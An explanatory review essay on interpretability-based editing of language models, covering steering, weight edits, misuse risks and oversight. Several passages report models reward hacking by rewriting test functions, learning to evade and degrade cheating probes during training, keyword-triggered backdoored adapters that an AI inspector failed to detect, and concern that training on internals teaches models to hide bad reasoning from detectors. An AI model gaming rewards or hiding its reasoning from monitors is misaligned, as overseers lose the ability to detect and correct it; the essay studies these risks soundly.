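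The same paper has a cleaner demonstration with images. The researchers trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. After ordinary training, the classifier got only 51.6% right on the worst combination of bird and background. The reliance penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The training labels could not have taught the classifier to separate bird from background, because the two always matched. To find the direction for "background", the researchers used 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Choosing what a model learns requires some information that the training data lack, though sometimes very little.

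### Tests outside Goodfire

Goodfire produced all of these results itself, using small models. TIME, which saw the November paper before publication, puts them at roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems (Booth, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*). Fel told Booth that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals inside them easier to read. The experiments don't test this prediction beyond 32 billion weights. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who commented on the manuscript but isn't an author, told Booth that the work "could be a breakthrough", depending in part on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns. In their interview earlier in the year, Balsam and McGrath agreed that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

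The closest independent evidence is less favourable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by rewriting the function that runs the tests. They ran every condition ten times. When they penalised answers that set off a probe trained on other kinds of cheating, most runs still ended in cheating, and the finished models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than the original model. The models first found forms of cheating that the probe already missed, and later their activations shifted in ways that lowered its readings, which could also make the probe less reliable for oversight.

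A simulated monitor that made its mistakes at random did as well or better, even when it was right only 70% of the time, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. Wong and colleagues calculate that against a random monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A probe that starts with the same accuracy but has predictable blind spots becomes less accurate once the model learns to exploit them during training.

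Two details may reconcile these findings with Goodfire's. First, Wong and colleagues suppressed the cheating much better with a probe trained on examples of that particular cheat, and one of Goodfire's detectors was trained on the same kind of file requests it had to catch. Second, Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems reduced cheating. Countdown became easy once a model learned where the target always lay, so solving it honestly soon earned as much reward as cheating. The answer-file experiment therefore seems to have been a favourable case on both counts, though Goodfire's other detector, built from generic programming examples, doesn't fit the first explanation.

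An accurate probe can also make a bad reward. In the Stanford student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B could identify correct Countdown solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they put the probe into the reward.

Detecting some kinds of cheating may not require a probe. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a model that cheated by copying a value from its prompt. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did a simple check of the text. Opening a forbidden file also shows up in the list of the model's actions, and Fel and colleagues didn't compare their method with directly penalizing the model when it does. The sycophancy result is harder to match with such checks, because the individual examples contained almost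 nothing to check.

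## Predicting side effects and combining edits

Researchers who edited activations, weights or the training process mostly found out what an edit did by running the model afterwards. Programmers, by contrast, can usually tell roughly what a function does from its name and documentation before they run it, and two functions that work separately normally still work in the same program. Goodfire had this comparison in mind in 2024, when it complained that developers couldn't edit or debug their models and offered features as the remedy. The comparison holds only if a feature's label predicts what changing the feature does, and if several edits can be made to the same model without interfering with each other.

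### What a label predicts

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features labelled by OpenAI's o4-mini. They reproduced the basic result. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee in English, German and Japanese text. Steering with it at a strength of 2 made the model finish "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

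Other labels were misleading. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fires on exposure in photography, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from an answer about camera settings. A feature labelled as being about climate change fires on more than 96% of all tokens.

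Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five coffee features, whose labels mention topics such as cafés, wine or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten matching terms for each label, then measured how strongly all five features activated on them. The feature with the matching label activated most strongly for only two of the five sets of terms. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but activated on different words and changed the model's writing in different ways.

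Even a sensible label didn't show what a feature would do at a given strength. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar was breaking down. A pigeon feature made the model name the American robin at every strength shown. The researchers fixed the random seed and showed one continuation per setting, so the soccer answer could be chance. They also chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, and gave no failure rate. Anthropic found that general ability survives within a certain range of strengths, but the researchers rightly note that a feature can also pass that test because it hardly does anything.

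In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested fewer features but sampled many more answers. Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering that feature alone at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also varied the strength, steered several features together, and compared the results with random directions of the same size. One feature of Qwen3-1.7B fired most strongly on statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

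| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

These are large edits, since the model's activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577. Turning the feature up made the disclaimers rarer, although one would expect from its label that this would preserve them or add more. At +500, the model also began to describe itself as deep in contemplation.

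Part of this change came from degraded writing. At strength +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repetitive phrasing, compared with 89 at strength 0. The usual automatic check missed this because it looks for very short answers and for single words or characters repeated many times in a row. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Turning it down to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly nine in ten of those answers were free of repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features by a rule they had fixed in advance and confirmed no other switches of this kind. They don't conclude that such switches are rare, because Qwen's writing was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style.

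### Why edits spill over

Some side effects come from overlapping directions, like those for Portuguese and tax filing in the made-up dictionary. If two directions d₁ and d₂, each of length 1, have a cosine of 0.3, adding 8 units along d₁ changes the reading along d₂ by:

8 × (d₁ · d₂) = 8 × 0.3 = 2.4

If later layers respond to the second feature once its reading passes 2, the edit has switched that feature on, although the engineer changed only the first. An engineer who knows about the overlap can correct for it by adding 8(d₁ − 0.3d₂) instead. This leaves the reading along d₂ unchanged and raises the reading along d₁ by 8 × (1 − 0.09) = 7.28, slightly less than the original 8.

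This correction doesn't scale to a whole dictionary. Each independent direction an engineer protects removes one dimension in which the edit can move, so an engineer can't protect all 131,072 features in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Most features don't need protection, because two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and adding 8 units along one moves the other by only about 0.13. The larger side effects come from close neighbours, which often have related meanings, and from the sum of many small changes.

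The overlap between two dictionary directions is also only a rough guide to what later layers will do. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a better approximation for small edits:

change in later feature j ≈ α (∇φ_j · d_f)

As before, α is the strength and d_f is the steered feature's direction. ∇φ_j is the direction in the edited layer that would raise later feature j fastest. Because ∇φ_j depends on the text the model is processing, the same edit can disturb one feature in a recipe and another in a contract.

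### Curved representations

Steering in a straight line causes a different problem when a model arranges a concept along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a rough circle, with the days in weekly order.

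On an idealised circle of radius 1 with the seven days evenly spaced around it, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day of the week. The midpoint of the arc is between Tuesday and Wednesday, at distance 1 from the centre. An engineer who gradually increases the strength of a straight-line edit therefore moves the model through activations it almost never produces by itself.

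Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the activations along it. A curve or curved surface of this kind is called a manifold. The two methods differ in what they interpolate, as t goes from 0 to 1:

straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

along the curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

The h's are activations, the u's are positions on the curve, and s turns a position into an activation. The most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that some of the words predicted along the line weren't days at all.

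To compare the methods, the researchers measured how far steering moved the model's output probabilities from their unsteered values, summed over the whole path. For weekdays, the total was 0.93 on the straight line and 0.34 on the curve. For questions about people's ages, the totals were 13.49 and 5.21. Across four tasks, the curve reduced the total by an average factor of 2.8. In another experiment, the model learned from its prompt that arbitrary words were arranged in a five-by-five grid. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged. Two edits could be combined cleanly there because the coordinates matched how the model arranges the words.

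Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the advantage is only at the points in between. This matters to an engineer who wants to adjust a trait by degrees, such as making writing slightly more formal, and much less to one who only wants to turn it on or off. The researchers also knew the order of the weekdays before fitting the curve, and every answer was a single word. They suggest that ordinary steering is brittle largely because it ignores curvature, but they haven't tested this for flattery or refusal, whose shape inside a model is unknown. A follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), learns the curve from the data without labels, which would remove the need to know the order in advance.

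### Forecasting side effects

Duan asked whether an engineer can predict which features will steer cleanly. He took 300 SAE features from each of four models, added each feature's direction, at strength 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages, and measured the edit's stability and collateral. Stability is the average cosine, ignoring its sign, between the edit's effect on the token scores in one passage and its average effect over all passages. A stability of 1 means that the edit always pushes the scores along the same line. Collateral is the number of later features that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the token scores.

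The forecasts come from a simple linear model that uses only properties Duan could compute without steering the feature. These include how crowded the directions around it are, which other features fire with it, and how strongly its direction would affect the token scores if it acted on them directly. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of later features disturbed was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

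Duan then used the forecasts to choose features he had kept out of the fitting, and steered them on new passages.

| Forecast clean vs forecast messy | Stability (higher is better) | Collateral (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (could be chance) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (could be chance) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
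| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (could be chance) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

Choosing features this way cut collateral by about a quarter in Llama, the largest of the four models, which is useful given how little compute the calculation takes. But stability was only 0.22, so even the features predicted to be clean changed Llama's output quite differently from one passage to the next. The groups were also small, with 25 to 32 features each.

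The forecasts are also specific to one model and one dictionary. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, while the direct effect on token scores best predicted collateral in Llama. When Duan replaced Llama's dictionary with one four times as large, the benefit of choosing features by forecast became less reliable and appeared in stability instead of collateral. An engineer therefore has to steer a sample of features in their own model before forecasting the rest. The forecast estimates how much else will change but doesn't identify what will change, and Duan didn't test whether it holds for long answers or strong edits.

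### Several features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested combined edits on three Qwen features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder about the cosmos. The features' directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24. Turning any one feature down to −500 left unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup, intact. When all three were turned down to −500, 7 of 72 answers were recipes with the right layout but invented codes in place of the content, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

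One possible reason is that the combined edit is larger. The three directions each have length 1 and their sum has length 1.91, so the joint edit at 500 is as large as a single edit at 955. The researchers therefore tested other edits of similar size. Random directions produced the invented codes in 6 of 2,400 answers, and the philosophy feature alone produced them in 1 of 90. Five other sets of three features never produced them in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways. In Qwen, the codes thus seem to depend on this particular combination.

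The same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B came out differently. Turning three features down together damaged 20.8% of answers to unrelated tasks, while turning one feature down by the same total amount damaged 12.5%. With 24 answers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Random directions of the same size damaged none of 120 answers. The choice of direction therefore mattered, but the harm from combining three features may have come mainly from their added strength. Either way, an engineer can't assume that three settings are safe together because each is safe alone.

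### Thousands of edits in sequence

Edits to facts accumulate in a different way, because each one permanently changes the weights that the next one modifies. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that popular editing methods damage a model in two phases. At first the model slowly forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly loses all coherence, and further edits stop working.

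The combined side effect of many edits depends heavily on whether their individual effects point in the same direction, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each edit shifts some unrelated stored value by 1% of its size. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total after n edits is about √n percent, or 10% after 100 edits and 100% after 10,000. If they all point the same way, the total is n percent, which reaches 100% after only 100 edits.

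Newer methods try to keep edits small and stop them from interfering with one another. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the collapse to the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. The model's general abilities depend on these directions, and repeated edits gradually distort them, so the paper's method, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that would disturb them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the editors that still work after long sequences of edits all rescale each new edit using running statistics. Without this step, performance collapses immediately. They prove that rescaling, combined with a standard penalty on large changes, makes successive edits nearly perpendicular and keeps their size bounded.

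The main difficulty may be writing facts one after another, rather than the number of facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) reports that writing 10,000 edits into a model at once still works well, while leading methods that write them sequentially do much worse. It proposes a sequential method that gives exactly the same weights as a single batch would. This is mathematically plausible for ROME-type edits, because the best solution for a batch depends on sums over all the edits, which an editor can update one fact at a time.

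The longest sequences of edits come from *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples, Llama-3-8B still answers correctly after 20,000 edits, while competing methods often lose early edits or produce nonsense. These examples were selected and use short factual questions, such as which river a ferry crosses. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) pursues the harder goal of edits that carry over to other contexts. Its method rehearses earlier edits while adding new ones, and it reports improvements with about 5,000 edits.

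Performance drops after far fewer edits on a more demanding test. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measures whether an edited model can use its new facts while following instructions. With the paper's own method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. That method wasn't designed for long sequences, but the contrast with 20,000 edits is probably also largely due to the test, since repeating a fact is easier than using it.

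Training on text may also work better for combining edits, as it did for teaching a model a single fact in depth. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches new facts through stories and practice questions. Over five successive batches, the model's performance on earlier batches declined modestly, and its MMLU score didn't fall.

### What to measure before shipping an edit

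Before shipping an edit, a developer needs to test the intended change on many prompts, with several random seeds, and at strengths above and below the chosen one. The feature's label can't replace these tests. The developer also needs to measure repetitive writing, which the usual checks can miss, and to test the model on both unrelated tasks and closely related topics. Comparing the edit with a random direction of the same size shows whether any damage comes from the feature or merely from the size of the edit.

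The developer has to run all of these tests with the other edits in place, and repeat the earlier tests whenever they add a new edit. Twenty edits make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. If n independent answers contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 96 answers per setting in the Qwen experiment could therefore rule out only failures more common than about 3%. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 answers without a failure.

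Software tests can't cover every input or combination either, but programmers can often prove that one part of a program never affects another, so they don't need to test the two together. Steering edits can't be separated this way because they all write to the same residual stream. Rivadeneira Quintero's gated modules come closest, since they stay inactive unless their trigger appears, but they are new circuits rather than changes to existing features.

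Ronge and colleagues suggest that following medicine's example would be better than trying to explain the mechanism. Regulators approve drugs without knowing everything they do in the body, if trials document their benefits and side effects in varied groups of patients. Such trials report how often each side effect occurs, whereas neither Ronge and colleagues nor Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could estimate how often labels are misleading.

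## Who gains from editable models

An attacker can use a less reliable edit than a developer can. A developer has to rule out rare failures, which takes thousands of test answers, but someone who wants a single harmful answer can discard unusable ones and try again. If an edited model gives a usable answer 20% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one 89% of the time. The attacker still has to recognise the usable answer, which is easy for code that can be tested by running it and hard in much of biology.

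The worry about misuse is as old as the first big demonstrations of feature editing. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) warned that the dials that make a model safer could also make it more harmful "in the wrong hands". Put as an argument, the worry has three premises:

1. Anyone who can reduce a harmful trait with an edit can increase it by reversing the edit.
2. Edits cost little.
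3. Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that better editing tools help attackers. Someone would also have to show that editing gives attackers something they can't get as easily in another way.

### Reversing an edit

Steering is the easiest edit to reverse because it only takes a change of sign. In Anthropic's study of social bias, the same feature made anti-abortion answers more or less common depending on its strength. Some training methods can also be reversed. In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath suggests that a developer could use examples of pirate speech to teach a model not to talk like a pirate. Someone with worse aims could also choose what a model learns from its training examples.

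Opposite edits don't always have opposite effects. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests on Qwen, the model gave fewer disclaimers about being an AI whether they turned the matching feature up or down.

A weight edit can be reversed exactly if it preserves enough information to recover the original weights. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B multiplied one component of each chosen neuron's output weights by −5, so anyone who knows the direction can divide by −5 to restore the original value, which also restores the looping. If the edit had set the component to zero, the original value couldn't be recovered from the edited weights alone. But an attacker seldom needs the exact original, since brief retraining brings back much of what most removal edits suppress. If the developer has also published the unedited model, the attacker can download that instead.

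Reversing an edit works better for dispositions than for capabilities. Reversing an edit that makes a model less flattering should make it more flattering, but reversing one that removes virology knowledge can at most restore what the model had, because turning up a feature for viruses adds no new facts about them.

### The cost of an edit

Applying an edit takes little computing power, as steering and Syed's small weight edits show, but finding the edit may take a lot. Cataloguing a model's features is expensive, and Axios pointed out that each model may need its own catalogue. Anthropic's researchers thought that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet might take more computing power than it took to train the model.

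The cost of building a feature dictionary protects obscure models more than popular ones. Once one group publishes a dictionary for an open model, as Google did for Gemma, anyone can use it for free, whatever their purpose.

An attacker could also have another AI find the edit, as the MIT group did with Astra. But Astra is a hosted model, so OpenAI can monitor or refuse such work. Models that an attacker could run privately are much worse at writing weights. When Goworek and colleagues asked models to write the weights of networks that play Breakout, Astra's networks scored an average of 457, while those by Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the best open-weight model they tried, scored between 19 and 68.

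This lead may not last long. Claude Opus 5, a hosted model from July 2026, scored about 31 on the same task, so the best open model in the November test was level with a leading hosted model from four months earlier. Breakout is a single game, and building a small game player differs from editing a language model, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how long restrictions on hosted editors would delay attackers.

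### What fine-tuning already offers

Internal edits can weaken a model's refusals. Anyone with a copy of the weights can already do this by fine-tuning, so editing helps them only if it improves on fine-tuning.

In comparisons on harmless tasks, feature-level editing adds little to what fine-tuning can already do. On AxBench, a LoRA scored far above steering with SAE features chosen by their labels, and choosing the features more carefully only brought steering roughly level with the LoRA. Braun and colleagues' hand-made edit could compete with LoRAs only when training examples were scarce. Syed's repair of Qwen was itself a form of fine-tuning, restricted to a few weights. These results suggest that better interpretability could make some misuse quicker or cleaner, but would not let an attacker with a downloaded model do much that was impossible before.

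Precision could matter more to an attacker who wants to distribute a doctored model. Rivadeneira Quintero's gated modules left the model's predictions on ordinary text unchanged, and harmful behaviour could stay hidden in the same way. But fine-tuning can hide behaviour too. Goworek and colleagues trained adapters (small sets of added weights) to misbehave only when a keyword appeared. When given the weights of one of these adapters and a harmless one, Astra identified the harmful adapter in 13 of 32 cases at one level of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at a higher level, no better than guessing.

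Some kinds of misuse don't require anyone to weaken a model's safeguards. *AI #193*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could break into a version of Firefox that lacked the latest fixes, on its own and for about $1,000, and that it never refused. A tool that removes refusals would therefore not help an attacker use that model for this task.

A customer of a hosted model has much less control than someone who has the weights, because the weights stay on the company's computers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, and Goodfire let them adjust features for a while. But the company decides which changes to allow, can inspect the results, and can withdraw the service. Better editing tools help such a customer misuse the model only if the company provides those tools or someone steals the weights.

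Developers have the most power to edit a model, and their customers usually can't see the changes. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's Eric Ho, lists removing "nationalist or ideological biases from foreign-trained models" as one benefit of editing. A company can use the same access to add its own biases, and Anthropic's experiments on political opinions suggest that the model's answers would shift to match. The dual-use argument misses this case if it covers only outsiders who download weights.

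### Released abilities are still abilities

Most feature edits studied so far bring out abilities a model already has rather than add new ones. One can therefore object that an attacker never gets more out of an edited model than its weights already support. Hu and colleagues' results fit this objection, since their edits hardly changed Qwen's scores on knowledge-heavy tests. On this view, developers set the upper limit on a model's misuse when they choose its training data. Filtering out hazardous documents before training lowers that limit, and editing features later can't raise it again.

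The objection is right about the limit, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Developers train a model to refuse because it has an ability they don't want people to use, so releasing that ability is the harm they fear. A model's weights can also support much more than the model does by default. Astra's repair raised Qwen's MATH-500 score about sixfold, and a developer who judged a model's dangers by its default behaviour could be wrong by a similar margin. Before publishing weights, developers would do better to test the model as an attacker would use it, without its refusals and with good prompts and many attempts.

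Some edits exceed the limit, as Rivadeneira Quintero's multiplication circuits did, but the agent that wrote them could already multiply. To write a dangerous skill into a model this way, an attacker needs an editor that already has the skill, and could often get the harmful help directly from that editor. The main exception is an attacker who wants to move a skill from a monitored model to a private one, but fine-tuning the private model on the monitored model's answers can already do some of that.

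### What defenders know

Defenders get the same tools as attackers, and a developer knows more about its own model because it has the training data, the earlier versions and its own test results. Goodfire gives the example of a ChatGPT model that became known for flattering users. Before its release, OpenAI's expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt "off". Goodfire thinks good interpretability tools might have traced this vague impression to specific changes and their causes in time, but nobody has tested this idea on that model.

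The value of the extra knowledge depends on who can make the last change to the model. The developer of a hosted model can watch how people misuse it, then edit the model and replace it for everyone at once. With an open model, anyone who downloads it can change it after release. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one, and an attacker has as much time as they like to undo the safeguards.

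Better editing probably helps defenders of hosted models more than attackers. To protect open models, defenders need to remove capabilities in a way that survives retraining and leaves the model's other abilities intact, which current methods don't allow. Inspection doesn't yet make up for this. Even when Astra correctly identified a tampered model in the Turing group's tests, it never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

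### Publishing interpretability research

Better editing tools could also do harm without an attacker if they help developers increase models' capabilities faster than anyone learns to control the models. In 2023, interpretability researchers argued over whether this was a reason to keep some of their work private. *Interpretability externalities case study*, written by a participant in the debate, traces it partly to H3, a new language-model architecture that some safety researchers on Twitter saw as a capabilities advance that had come out of interpretability. The participant thinks H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

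In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) observe that a system is usually easier to improve once people understand it. They found that interpreting particular networks had so far led to very few gains in capability, and that most advances had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error. This didn't reassure them, because interpretability had not been especially useful for safety either, and they expected its usefulness for both to grow together.

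A simple formula shows what follows from that expectation. If a tool of quality x advances safety by ax and capabilities by cx, its net benefit is:

(a − c)x

Improving the tool makes the net effect larger but never changes its sign. Researchers should therefore be most eager to publish their best work if a is greater than c, and most careful to guard it if a is smaller. Hobbhahn and Chan think the ratio of a to c varies between pieces of work. They recommend publishing work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and at first sharing work with a lot of potential only with a few trusted people and organisations. They also warn that five harmless publications are weak evidence that a sixth will be harmless, because a few publications are likely to have most of the impact.

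The researchers who were consulted disagreed about secrecy. Nate Soares wanted a large community that would share its findings only among its members and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. A contributor listed only as Lucius thought real safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he expected that much understanding to bring a high risk of massive capability gains. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy. He thought the choice of research matters more than the choice to publish, since most work that would be directly harmful to publish probably isn't worth doing. Stephen Casper observed that many interpretability methods are safer to publish because they make models perform worse, but he named model editing tools as an exception.

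In the comments, one reader argued that so many more people work on capabilities than on interpretability that publishing must improve the relative progress of safety. Another comment quotes an argument that tools get better because their users make thousands of small improvements. By that argument, it would be acceptable for capabilities to arrive six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models and did. Six months is a guess, but the argument applies well to editing. Neuronpedia's labels and Google's public dictionaries let outsiders discover that labels can mislead.

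More recent evidence strengthens the link between interpretability and capabilities. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention layers with many fundamental improvements to models, and encourages researchers to look for more ways to use analysis to improve them. Someone who wants slower progress could cite the same history as a reason for caution.

Models may have learned to edit weights from published research. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included people's earlier experiments. Goworek and colleagues also suspect that newer models were trained on more interpretability papers and code, though they think practice at long coding tasks may have contributed too. In one of the MIT experiments, Astra analysed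 small language models with a published technique that nobody had mentioned to it.

### Goodfire and the frontier companies

By 2026 the debate had moved on to using interpretability in training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a Google DeepMind employee, defends this research. One reason it gives is that frontier companies would have to change highly optimised training systems to adopt the results, and would do so only for major gains. A commenter disagreed and estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take "at most a few days".

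Some critics expect Goodfire to sell such methods to frontier companies. The DeepMind author doubts that this is Goodfire's main plan, because there are only about five possible customers and none would pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the methods, which the author puts at $25 million at most. The author thinks companies that fine-tune open models are a more likely market.

McGrath has responded to the broader suspicion that interpretability will help create superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He wrote in February 2026 that he does not want to do this and that Goodfire is not trying to. The company's goal, he says, is to extract discoveries from specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and that doesn't require a general superintelligence. But in the same essay he says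 he expects intentional design to give "a dramatically better return to scale" and wants the work to be relevant to frontier models. If it does give that return, companies that do want superintelligence will have good reason to use it.

### Models that edit other models

The MIT experiments made recursive self-improvement seem less remote to some observers, who speculated that a future AI could adjust its own weights and set off a runaway process, according to Hindustan Times. Maxime Fournes of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, called weight-space programming "terribly reckless".

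Goworek and colleagues reply that running a frontier model as an editor may well cost more than training the small network from scratch, and that this cost would probably undermine weight editing as a route to recursive self-improvement. A comparison of two repairs of Qwen supports them. Astra's session took about 20 hours, whereas the edits Syed found using gradients took at most nine minutes each. In Syed's own tests on MATH-500, one of Syed's edits scored 45.7% and Astra's scored 52.1%. But Syed already knew what the fault was, so the nine minutes don't include the time needed to diagnose it.

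The cost argument is also weaker for large models. Training a frontier model costs so much that even a very expensive editing session could pay for itself, if editing worked at that scale. *Position*, an ICML 2026 paper, claims that generated weights often match fine-tuning while reducing the cost of adapting a model by orders of magnitude. This claim is about generative modelling of weights, not a general-purpose language model that diagnoses and edits another network.

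Better evidence against a runaway process is how quickly the gains have run out. Suppose each round of editing gains a fraction r of what the previous round gained. If the first round gains g and r is less than 1, the total can never exceed:

g / (1 − r)

If each round gains a tenth as much as the one before (r = 0.1), a first gain of 40 points leads to a total below 45 points, however many rounds follow. The total can grow without limit only if r is at least 1. Astra's edit gained 40 points by removing one fault, and similar attempts gained almost nothing on Gemma 3 270M, which didn't have that fault. These results don't measure r directly, because Qwen was not the editor. The edited models are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, so nobody knows whether a frontier model could edit itself into a better editor.

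AI can speed up AI research without anyone editing weights directly. thezvi quotes a warning from Anthropic's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Models that write code and run experiments could cause that acceleration even if weight editing never works on large models. Weight editing looks like a minor contributor by comparison, at least for now.

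### What would change the balance

The dual-use argument is strongest for edits that change the dispositions of a popular open-weight model. Anyone with a copy of the model can make such edits, which are often reversible and cost little once someone has published the tools. But fine-tuning already gives attackers much of what they want. The evidence comparing editing with fine-tuning comes mostly from harmless tasks, so a controlled study of how much editing helps an attacker with limited skill and money would do more to settle the question than further argument.

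The case for restricting editing tools would become much stronger if that study found that editing works where fine-tuning fails, for instance on models trained to resist fine-tuning. If an edit removed a model's most dangerous abilities and determined retraining could not restore them, that would favour defenders, since a developer could then publish the model's weights without those abilities. For the speed of AI progress, the main result to watch for is an edit that makes a large model measurably better at editing.

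## Oversight, auditing and law for edited models

An edited model is worth checking even when no attacker is involved, because the developer's own edits can have unintended effects, and customers and regulators may not know about the edits. Checking becomes even harder if the developer has used the model's internal signals to shape it, because an inspector would want to read those same signals.

### Internal signals as a test set

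Some safety researchers want to use interpretability only for testing. A developer would train a model on its behaviour alone and inspect its internals afterwards, for example with a probe for deception. Such a probe might expose a model that gives good answers for bad reasons, but its results are hard to trust if the model was rewarded during training for how its internals look.

Critics think Goodfire's programme creates this problem. In February 2026 the company announced a $150 million funding round, and themanxloiner asked other LessWrong readers how much this mattered (*themanxloiner's shortform*). One commenter expected it to make interpretability harder overall, because Goodfire openly plans to train against the measurements that researchers have. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the same forum, calls such training the Most Forbidden Technique, which is the critics'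 name for it. They fear that if training penalises the bad thoughts a detector finds in a model's activations, those thoughts will persist in a form the detector misses.

A more careful version of the objection appears in the comments on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, the Google DeepMind employee's defence of this research. Developers can examine a model's behaviour, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its activations. If they train only on behaviour, they can still look for bad motives in the chain of thought and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the signs of bad motives disappear, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide them, and developers have no deeper level to check.

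The DeepMind employee replies that some of the evidence in activations may survive training, since a model might evade simple probes but not more complicated ones. The employee also points out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to train on behaviour but never on internals. One commenter adds that reward models, which developers have used for years, are basically probes on a language model's last layer, and that using them doesn't seem to have done interpretability much harm. But a reward model is normally a separate network from the one being trained, so this precedent supports reading rewards from a frozen copy more than reading them from the model itself.

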